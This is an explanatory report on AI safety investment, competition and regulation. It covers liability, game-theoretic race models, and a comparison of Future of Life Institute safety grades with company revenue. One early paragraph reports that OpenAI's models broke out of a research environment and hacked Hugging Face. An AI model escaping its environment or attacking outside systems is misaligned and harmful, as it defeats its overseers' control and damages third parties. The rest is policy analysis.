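# AI safety spending, market success and what they mean for regulation

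## What safety investment and market success mean for AI companies

Companies that build advanced AI models devote money, staff and time to making them safe while competing for customers and investors. People who study AI governance disagree about whether this investment helps or hurts the companies commercially. A common worry is that the companies that win the market are not necessarily those that invest most in safety. This holds even if safety investment and commercial success are largely unrelated. A stronger version is that investing in safety makes companies less competitive, so careful firms lose. Both versions concern frontier AI companies, the few that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind.

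How governments should regulate AI depends partly on whether safety spending helps companies compete. If customers paid for safety in full, governments could limit themselves to punishing fraud and requiring companies to publish their test results. If careful companies lose customers to less careful ones, a rule that binds every competitor would remove the disadvantage of acting alone. Customers may also pay for some kinds of safety and not others, in which case lawmakers would have to work out which kinds customers ignore.

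In August 2026, David Sacks, an investor and formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, publicly attacked the idea of a regulatory agency for AI as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that this would handicap the US against China. He was criticising Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who favours some regulation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sided with Amodei on this point, arguing that the more than 3,000 restaurants in San Francisco still compete even though they are all subject to food safety, labour and liability rules. The comparison is a fair answer to the fear that rules kill competition, but it doesn't address the harder question of whether AI companies would operate safely without rules.

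### Spending, visible practice and harm avoided

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment investment is the staff, computing power, money and delay a company accepts to make its models aligned and safe. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, lists some of Anthropic's investments. The company screens papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data, employs testers who attack the model to find its weak points, investigates users whose requests look suspicious, and runs separate AI models that check what people ask Claude and what Claude answers. OpenAI accepted a delay when it paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

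An outsider would struggle to add all this up. Some of the work also has two purposes, because research into whether a model follows instructions makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

Outsiders can see a company's safety practice through the tests it reports, the policies it publishes and the audits it allows. The best-known attempt to grade this practice is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned on catastrophic risk from AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. They relied largely on public documents, along with a survey that four of the companies did not answer. Under such a method, a careful company that publishes little will score badly, while one with a good written policy may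 score well before anyone knows whether it will follow that policy. Mistral, a French company that releases its models for customers to run and alter themselves, objected that the approach penalises open models, since its customers add the safety controls their own situation requires.

Safety outcomes, meaning the harm a company avoids, are what the public cares about, but they are the hardest thing to measure because nobody can observe an accident that did not happen. People count incidents instead, and raw counts mislead when products have very different numbers of users. In late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Claude, by press accounts, had tens of millions. Suppose every AI product caused one serious harm a year per ten million users. ChatGPT would then have 80 incidents a year and a rival with 40 million users would have four, even though the two were equally safe. A few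 years without an incident also proves very little about the gravest dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Revenue, users, share and valuation

Claims about market success need the same care, because AI companies usually report their revenue as an unaudited run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to press reports that Kahn summarised, Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, while its latest completed quarter had brought in more than $11.5 billion. Four quarters at $11.5 billion would total $46 billion. The run rate and the quarterly figure both measure revenue, not profit, and both can be right, because a run rate is based on the most recent months, which in a growing company are the largest.

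ChatGPT leads in users, but figures that OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors in the summer of 2025 had Anthropic slightly ahead in sales of model access to other software makers, at $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion. Estimates of market share also depend on the source and what it measures. Kahn cites a survey that gave Anthropic about a third of the enterprise market and OpenAI a quarter, but the surveyor, Menlo Ventures, has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers.

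Valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, depends on the profits they expect it to make. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, and at $965 billion in May. Its valuation grew about two and a half times in those months, but the safety of its models presumably did not improve by as much.

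### Why a market may pay too little for safety

Economists use the term "externality" for a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a sale and so is missing from the price. When someone buys a hard wooden floor for an upstairs flat, the price they agree with the shop doesn't account for the neighbour who will hear every footstep. AI models create the same problem on a larger scale. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers can harm patients who were never customers of the company that made the model.

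Information asymmetry means that the seller knows more about the product's safety than the buyer can find out. For example, diners cannot see into a restaurant's kitchen. If they pay clean and dirty restaurants the same because both look alike from the table, the owner of the clean one bears the extra cost and has a reason to clean less. Similarly, an AI company knows what it trained its model on and what its internal tests found, while a customer sees mostly the model's answers. Alignment is especially hard for customers to judge because it includes how a model behaves when nobody is checking, and a customer's trial is a form of checking.

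A hypothetical example shows how the two problems combine. A safeguard costs a company $10 per customer and prevents $24 of expected harm, $4 to the customer and $20 to strangers, so it is well worth having. But a customer who cares only about his own losses will pay at most $4 for it. The company loses $6 on every sale, and a rival without the safeguard can undercut it. If customers also think there is only a 50% chance that the safeguard works as the company claims, they will pay at most $2.

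### What can make safety pay

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, changes this sum directly. Let *p* be the probability that customers attach to the company's safety claim, and *q* the share of the harm to strangers that courts make the company pay. The safeguard then covers its cost when

4*p* + 20*q* ≥ 10.

With full trust (*p* = 1), courts have to shift at least 30 percent of the outside harm back onto the company, and with half trust they have to shift at least 40 percent. Full trust is not enough if the company has no liability.

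Lawsuits over AI harms have begun. A legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. AI litigation can involve sums large enough to get companies' attention. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, and Kahn thought that a defeat in court might have bankrupted it. But that was a copyright dispute with identifiable authors and books, whereas a victim of an AI-assisted crime has to find out which model the criminal used and prove that it made a difference. A company also cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns, so any harm beyond that amount adds nothing to its expected liability.

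Insurance can make a company pay now for a distant risk. An insurer that expects fewer claims from a careful company can charge it less, and may refuse to cover a reckless one. But the insurer has to be able to tell them apart, so the information problem applies here too. Insurers also have no claims history from which to set a price for harms that have never happened.

A public failure may damage a company's reputation and reduce its future sales by driving away customers who would otherwise have stayed. Customers will leave only if they hear about the failure, care about it, and have an alternative. They may well not care if the failure harmed strangers.

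Buyers who need reliability are a more dependable source of reward because they would suffer the harm themselves, as a bank would if its AI system leaked client records. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Such buyers can also check part of what they pay for, since they see in daily work whether a model follows instructions. They don't see whether it would help a stranger with a biological weapon, and a bank has less reason to pay to find out.

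Where a company has listed shares, researchers can estimate what a safety failure cost it by means of an event study, which compares the share price's movement with that of the market. Take a share that stands at $100 on the evening before an accident and at $92 the evening after. Over the same day the whole market falls by 3 percent. If this share normally moves in step with the market, it would have fallen to $97 anyway, and the accident accounts for the remaining $5. With one billion shares outstanding, investors have marked the company down by $5 billion. In general,

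abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return),

where researchers estimate *α* (the share's usual drift) and *β* (how strongly it follows the market) from the months before the event. In the example *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, which gives −8 − (−3) = −5 percent. The result is the investors' guess at all future losses together, from fines to lost sales, and it is only as good as the assumption that no other news about the company came out that day. The method is of no use for a company without a traded share. Anthropic was still preparing to list in August 2026, and funding rounds months apart cannot isolate the effect of one bad day.

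### Three positions on safety and competition

In June 2024, a speaker on *All-In*, a podcast about technology and markets, said that among the many companies racing towards artificial general intelligence, those that care more about safety than the others are going to lose. The speaker called the effect Darwinian, and the situation perhaps tragic. "Darwinian" implies that cautious companies would lose market share to the others even if no chief executive gave in to the temptation to lower standards. Formal models of such races produce this result only under certain conditions. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, made the same argument more than two years later, writing that a company with a stricter standard than its rivals "simply falls behind them". He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree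 on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Fauchet wants limits that bind everyone, including countries. Sacks, in his attack on a "DMV for AI", applied similar logic to nations but opposed a regulator, arguing that strict rules would make America the careful competitor that loses to China.

Amodei holds that business customers want safe models. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn, and he spoke of "synergies" between safety research and products that appeal to companies. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) paraphrases him as saying that enterprises want models that people can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. He also argues that companies selling to other companies have less reason to make their products addictive than consumer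 businesses, which tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers.

In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves" with its safety work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He also doesn't think that pressure from customers is enough to make AI companies safe. In September 2026, according to Nautilus, he called for regulation of all frontier AI companies in the United States, with transparency and outside audits. Sacks regards such proposals as regulatory capture, an attempt to get rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei replies that the company tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and spare smaller ones.

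Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that voluntary safety measures fail without laws to back them. Companies have an incentive to release products before their competitors do, "even if they have the best intentions", he said in Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). On his argument, competition can weaken careful companies' safety promises even while those companies prosper. He wants "an FDA for AI", modelled on the American agency that approves medicines, which would require companies to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. He had earlier made the comparison with medicines in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, adding that politicians move more slowly than the industry and that safety standards would give them time to catch up. He accused American AI companies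 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) of lobbying against binding standards while remaining "less regulated than restaurants".

Safety frameworks are policies in which AI companies state which capabilities count as dangerous and what they will do on reaching them. In *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, accepts that these policies are useful as one layer of defence, but objects that companies can break them without serious consequences and that the profit motive can erode them.

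Others see more value in voluntary action. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation. Londono also noted that the document left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

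## Why competition can push safety spending down, and when it does not

A voluntary safety standard is likely to last only if companies gain little by breaking it while their rivals follow it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large that gain is and what would remove it. A small invented example illustrates most of the argument.

### Two companies in one market

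Suppose two companies evenly share a market worth 100. Each can spend 10 on safety or skip it. If only one company skips it, that company can release its product sooner and takes 10 points of the market from its rival. Each company that skips safety also causes outsiders an expected harm of 30, and courts make it pay a fraction *L* of that harm.

If both companies spend, each keeps 50 − 10 = 40. If only one skips, it earns 60 − 30*L*, while its careful rival gets 40 − 10 = 30. If both skip, neither takes any share from the other, and each earns 50 − 30*L*. A company's own earnings are therefore:

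| | Rival spends | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends | 40 | 30 |
| Company skips | 60 − 30*L* | 50 − 30*L* |

Skipping saves a company 10 in costs, gives it 10 more of the market and adds 30*L* in damages, so it changes the company's earnings by 20 − 30*L*, whatever the rival does. When *L* is below 2/3, skipping raises earnings, so both companies skip.

Both companies may end up worse off if they skip safety spending. Suppose *L* = 1/2. If both spend, they earn 40 each. Either could earn 45 by being the only one to skip, but if both skip, they earn 35 each. A law that forced both to spend would then raise each company's profit by 5. Such a law would raise profits for any *L* between 1/3 and 2/3, so even companies that care only about profit would have a reason to ask for regulation of their own industry. Below 1/3, they would prefer no rule, but society would still be better off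 with one, because skipping saves the two companies 20 in total and causes harm of 60.

Write *c* for the cost of safety, *d* for the share a company gains by skipping alone, and *H* for the harm. A company skips when

*L* < (*c* + *d*) / *H*,

and both would profit from a binding rule when *L* lies between *c*/*H* and (*c* + *d*)/*H*.

Rivalry between the companies affects the threshold only through *d*. If buyers can see which product is safe, so that skipping safety spending wins no market share, *d* is 0 and the threshold falls to 1/3. Each company, deciding alone, then makes the same choice the two would make together. If buyers also shift 10 percentage points of market share away from a company that skips safety spending, even a very small liability makes the spending worthwhile.

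Where companies have no liability, a regulator could fine those that skip safety spending. Skipping it is worth 20 to a company in this case, so the expected fine must exceed 20 to deter it. A regulator that catches one offender in ten would need a fine of more than 200, twice the value of the whole market.

### Races for a large prize

In the example the careless company wins part of the market, but much of the published theory assumes a much larger reward for coming first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a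 rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − *µ*/(*en*),

or zero once *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. The number of teams matters because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway. It gives up little by making its own unlikely victory more dangerous, and it still gains by improving its chances. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

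The rough commercial equivalent of enmity is how much a company loses when a rival finishes first. But the model leaves out customers and courts, and it assumes the race has an end. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also noted that late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and see more of the market before committing. Companies have less reason to cut safety for speed when being first is worth little.

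In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. The game was idealised, so it is weak evidence of how far a real company would go, but the results suggest that the pressure comes from competition as well as from a taste for risk.

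Newer models also account for firms' limited budgets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

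This gives another reading of the dispute between Sacks and Amodei over regulatory capture. An AI company that asks for rules could be in the middle range of the two-firm game, where it would earn more if everyone had to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago News that firms may support common constraints because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. We can't tell from the theory whether a particular company has that motive.

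Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put numbers on the pressure. He asked by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a company will accept it. For *N* companies the answer is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*r* is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same money a month later. *r* is multiplied by *N* because a company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The rest of the formula represents the contest for commercial leadership, where *κ* measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's figures for three companies, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set the same pace for all three, none could gain on the others, and the hurdle would be just *r*, or 0.25 percent.

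In this calculation, three racing companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. These figures are not a forecast, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. When he started from 25 percent instead, a common rule still cut the risk to about 4 percent, but the contest for leadership accounted for less of the difference.

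### Can companies hold back on their own?

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, described safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other, gain a lot if all of them cooperate, lose a lot if none do, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating. In the two-firm game with *L* = 1/2, a company that stays careful alone drops from 40 to 30, while the company that cheats gains only 5. A careful company might therefore give up its policy mainly because it fears being the only one to keep it. That fear is relevant when companies make their promises to pause conditional on what rivals do.

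One company's restraint may still persuade others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that a credible commitment to caution can do this and can leave all the firms better off. The effect is modest in Gan's calculation. If one of three companies slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they give to research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

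Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, were more optimistic about some circumstances. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies has the firms pace themselves, with the leader pausing when it gets too far ahead of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either behaviour can be an equilibrium, so the outcome may depend on what each firm expects of the other.

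The result depends on the disaster ruining the firms too. If outsiders bear most of the harm, the firms have the same incentives as in the low-risk case. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account.

The two models also differ on whether companies should know about each other's progress, which matters for transparency laws. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information increases the risk of disaster. For two teams with *µ* and *e* equal to 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent when each learns its own capability, and it is also 67 percent when both know everything. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and can use what they know only to judge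 how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms play a repeated game and can punish a rival that breaks away. AI companies release new models every few months, so the repeated game seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them expects a lead that the others can't close.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a safety rule would help. In its model, unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but face a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more. In a short race for a big prize, everyone does better if all are safe once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but developers adopt safety voluntarily only once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. A rule helps between them, changes nothing above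 0.78, and below 0.33 slows developers who would be better off moving fast.

Safe strategies win more easily in a long race, where the income from each step matters more than the distant prize. At a setback risk of 0.6, for example, unsafe developers dominate the short race, while safe ones dominate the long race. Han and his co-authors therefore warned against regulating without knowing how long the race will be. Their warning is incomplete, however, because they measure welfare by the players' average payoff. They also tried cases in which the racers share the setback, but these still leave out losses to outsiders. In the two-firm game, too, both companies prefer to skip safety when *L* is below 1/3, even though the harm to outsiders is three times what they save.

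All these results assume that a rule can apply to every competitor. A national law doesn't apply to foreign companies. The research organisation RAND has modelled the race as a contest between countries, in which the incentives also favour acceleration. Sacks's worry about China is a version of this problem.

### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety spending also improves the product, as Amodei argues, and competition can then encourage it. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes cost the agency money, so an agency that trains its chatbot to avoid them has lower costs and can take business from the others. Because part of this gain comes at its rivals' expense, competing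 agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits.

The supplier of the model, however, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it has to bargain with each of them over the fee and gets back only part of what they save. Frontier AI companies that sell access to their models are in the same position, so even here the market may pay them too little for safety. Tsoy found that a legal minimum raises safety investment, though a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

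He also limited the model to ordinary errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and left out catastrophic risks. His result therefore applies to failures that harm the buyer, such as a leak of a bank's client records.

When dangers are hidden, the effect of competition on safety spending depends largely on whether buyers find out before it is too late. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public discovers a developer's disregard for safety, after which nobody adopts its product. In the two-firm game with no liability, a company that is the only one to skip safety work would then earn 60 if nobody finds out and nothing if somebody does, while being careful earns it a certain 40. A one-in-three chance of discovery lowers the expected payoff from skipping to 40, which removes the temptation to go first. Real customers, however,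 rarely abandon a product so completely. Askell and her co-authors also warned against waiting for failures to show which systems are unsafe, since some failures might be irreversible.

The same paper asks why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Its most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made failures more expensive for companies in older industries. In the two-firm game, *L* is higher for these companies and *d* is lower.

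### When safety gets cheaper

In the two-firm game, better safety research helps by lowering the liability needed to make companies careful. If it cuts the cost of safety from 10 to 4, that liability falls from 2/3 to 14/30, or just under a half. But companies in the game can only be careful or careless, while real ones can also use better safeguards as a reason to go faster.

Gan's model allows for this. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the three companies keep the same pace, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. When the companies respond by speeding up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Requiring every company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, cuts the risk to 54 percent, even though the companies again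 put more into research.

The offset is only partial in these cases, so it isn't a reason to neglect safety research. Fudenberg and Koh even found that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that stays within the safe limit can advance more quickly. But racing can remain an equilibrium in their model even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In both analyses, technical progress reduces the problem but leaves some of the incentive to race.

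### One dominant company or many

If competition pushes companies to cut corners, having fewer companies may be safer, and most of the race models support this. Gan's calculation gives a 53 percent risk of catastrophe with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace stays the same as companies join. If each new company instead adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he tried. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

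A large lead also reduces the pressure to cut safety. In the 2013 model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to full safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 gives full safety. Askell and her co-authors likewise expected a front-runner to have less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. They also thought a company able to keep all competitors out would probably have weaker market incentives to be safe, though it would still have some.

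The two-firm game shows why concentration can help safety when competition rewards haste and harm it when competition rewards care. If the two companies merge, the single firm earns 100, pays 20 for safety and causes harm of 60 if it skips safety. With no rival to take share from, it skips only if *L* is below 1/3. The merger removes the race but not the externality, so with no liability the monopolist still skips. If buyers can recognise safety and would leave a careless company, two competitors have a strong reason to be careful, but a monopolist's customers have nowhere else to go.

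Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, confirmed that a monopolist may release a dangerous product too early and worked out how much liability would correct this. If a safe product earns the company 1 and gives consumers an extra benefit of *C*, the company should pay the harm from an unsafe product divided by 1 + *C*. With a consumer benefit of 2 and a harm of 30, the right amount is 10. The company receives only a third of the benefits in this example, so charging it for all of the harm would make it too cautious.

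In the model with a second company, even well-designed liability could fail. Both companies may rush to release first, although they would earn more in total by testing for longer. But if pre-release tests reveal little and the two products are likely to share the same faults, each company may hold back, hoping the other will try its product on the public first. Competition then delays release for longer than is best for the two companies together.

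Merging companies is an expensive way to slow a race, since a firm without rivals can charge its customers more. Limiting every company's computing power could backfire in markets with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that extra resources can reduce the danger in such markets, because the firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed. In Gan's model, going from three companies to two lowers risk by 22 points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69. Such a rule could conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

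## Nine AI companies' safety grades compared with their revenue

In theory, competition can hurt careful companies or help them, depending on what buyers notice and how much of the harm courts make companies pay for. Comparing companies' grades in the AI Safety Index with their revenue gives a rough test. In 2026 the two companies with the best grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, also had the highest revenue among those with comparable figures. But very few companies have such figures, and a year earlier OpenAI earned far more than Anthropic, although Anthropic already had the better grade.

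### How the reviewers arrive at a score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) groups its 37 indicators into six domains. Six indicators cover risk assessment, such as whether independent experts can test a model before its release. Nine cover current harms and include results on four safety benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Safety frameworks, governance and existential safety have four indicators each. Existential safety covers a company's preparations for AI that might match or exceed human abilities. The remaining ten indicators measure how openly a company shares information. Thirty-five indicators come from the previous edition, and the institute added one on serious incidents and one on military use.

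The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly from public documents and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Seven reviewers, including machine-learning professors and governance specialists, then gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise. They judged the companies against an absolute standard, not against each other, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator in a domain.

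The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, where a B is 3.0, a C+ is 2.3 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains, so existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed. A gap as small as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud probably means nothing.

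Even the best companies did poorly. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, and no company got above a D+ for existential safety. Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed outright.

### Finding comparable revenue

Quarterly revenue is a safer basis for comparison than a run rate. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, disclosed $17 billion for the same quarter, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*.

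Anthropic's revenue includes everything that cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI's includes only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead but probably doesn't account for all of it, because Anthropic's revenue would have to be more than 40 percent lower for OpenAI to be ahead.

xAI is harder to place because it now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports. However, most of this money came from renting out data centres to other developers, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). Anthropic is one of the tenants, so part of xAI's apparent success is really a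 cost of Anthropic's. The segment also includes the social network X. Sales of xAI's own models must therefore be lower than $7.56 billion, possibly by a lot.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising, and much of what they build improves products that customers don't pay for separately. Alibaba Cloud sells all kinds of computing, not just AI. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral also lack a comparable revenue figure for the quarter.

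| Company | Safety score, summer 2025 | Safety score, summer 2026 | Revenue, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | $17 billion |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | $10 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | no separate figure |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | no separate figure |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | no comparable figure |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | no comparable figure |
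| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | less than $7.56 billion |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | no comparable figure |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | no comparable figure |

### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It suits these data because it ignores the size of the gaps between companies, and nobody knows whether the step from an F to a D is as large as that from a C to a B. It also allows xAI to be included, because xAI ranks third of three whatever its exact model sales were.

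The first step is to rank the companies on safety and again on revenue. For each company, one then takes the difference *d* between its two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares. With *n* companies, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Anthropic ranks first on both safety and revenue, OpenAI second and xAI third. Every *d* is 0, so *ρ* = 1, the highest value possible. But three companies can be ranked in only six orders, so a perfect correlation would turn up one time in six even if safety had nothing to do with revenue.

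Adding one more company could change the correlation a great deal. If Google DeepMind's models brought in more revenue than Anthropic's, Google DeepMind would rank first on revenue and third on safety, Anthropic and OpenAI would each drop one place on revenue, and xAI would stay last. The squared rank differences would be 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 6, and the correlation would fall to 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

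Including the smaller developers requires one assumption, that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each earned less than OpenAI. This seems safe, although their order among themselves and relative to xAI is unknown. The correlation would be lowest if Mistral earned the most of these four, followed by DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai. The squared rank differences would then total 20, giving *ρ* = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43 for the six companies. The opposite order would give the highest correlation, 1. The correlation is positive in any order because Anthropic and OpenAI lead both rankings. However, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.43 about one time in five.

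Complete figures for all nine companies wouldn't settle the matter either. With so few companies, the correlation would have to reach 0.6 for the probability of getting one that high by chance to fall below 5 percent. Even then, it would show only that safety grades and revenue go together, not whether one causes the other.

### The same comparison a year earlier

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was roughly $3.8 billion, calculated from its revenue a year later, which was about 2.6 times as high. Anthropic's revenue for the whole second half of 2025 was lower, at about $3.4 billion. Its revenue was $4.59 billion for the full year and $1.16 billion for the first half, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. The business that is now SpaceX's AI segment took in $813 million in the third quarter.

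OpenAI was therefore first on revenue in that quarter, with Anthropic almost certainly second and xAI third. On safety, Anthropic led the institute's summer 2025 edition with 2.64, ahead of OpenAI at 2.10 and xAI at 1.23. OpenAI and Anthropic each differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences sum to 2 and *ρ* = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Half of the six possible orders of three companies would give a correlation at least this high.

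Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the spring of 2026. In the first quarter, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion and Anthropic's was $4.8 billion. In the second, Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion and OpenAI's was about $6.7 billion. The correlation between safety grades and revenue rose from 0.5 to 1 over the year because of this change in revenue, while Anthropic's safety score moved by only 0.02.

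A score that hardly changes can't easily explain a sudden jump in sales. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have taken years to reach large customers, or safety may have begun to matter only once its models were good enough to compete. Supporting either explanation would require evidence about why customers bought, which the scores don't provide.

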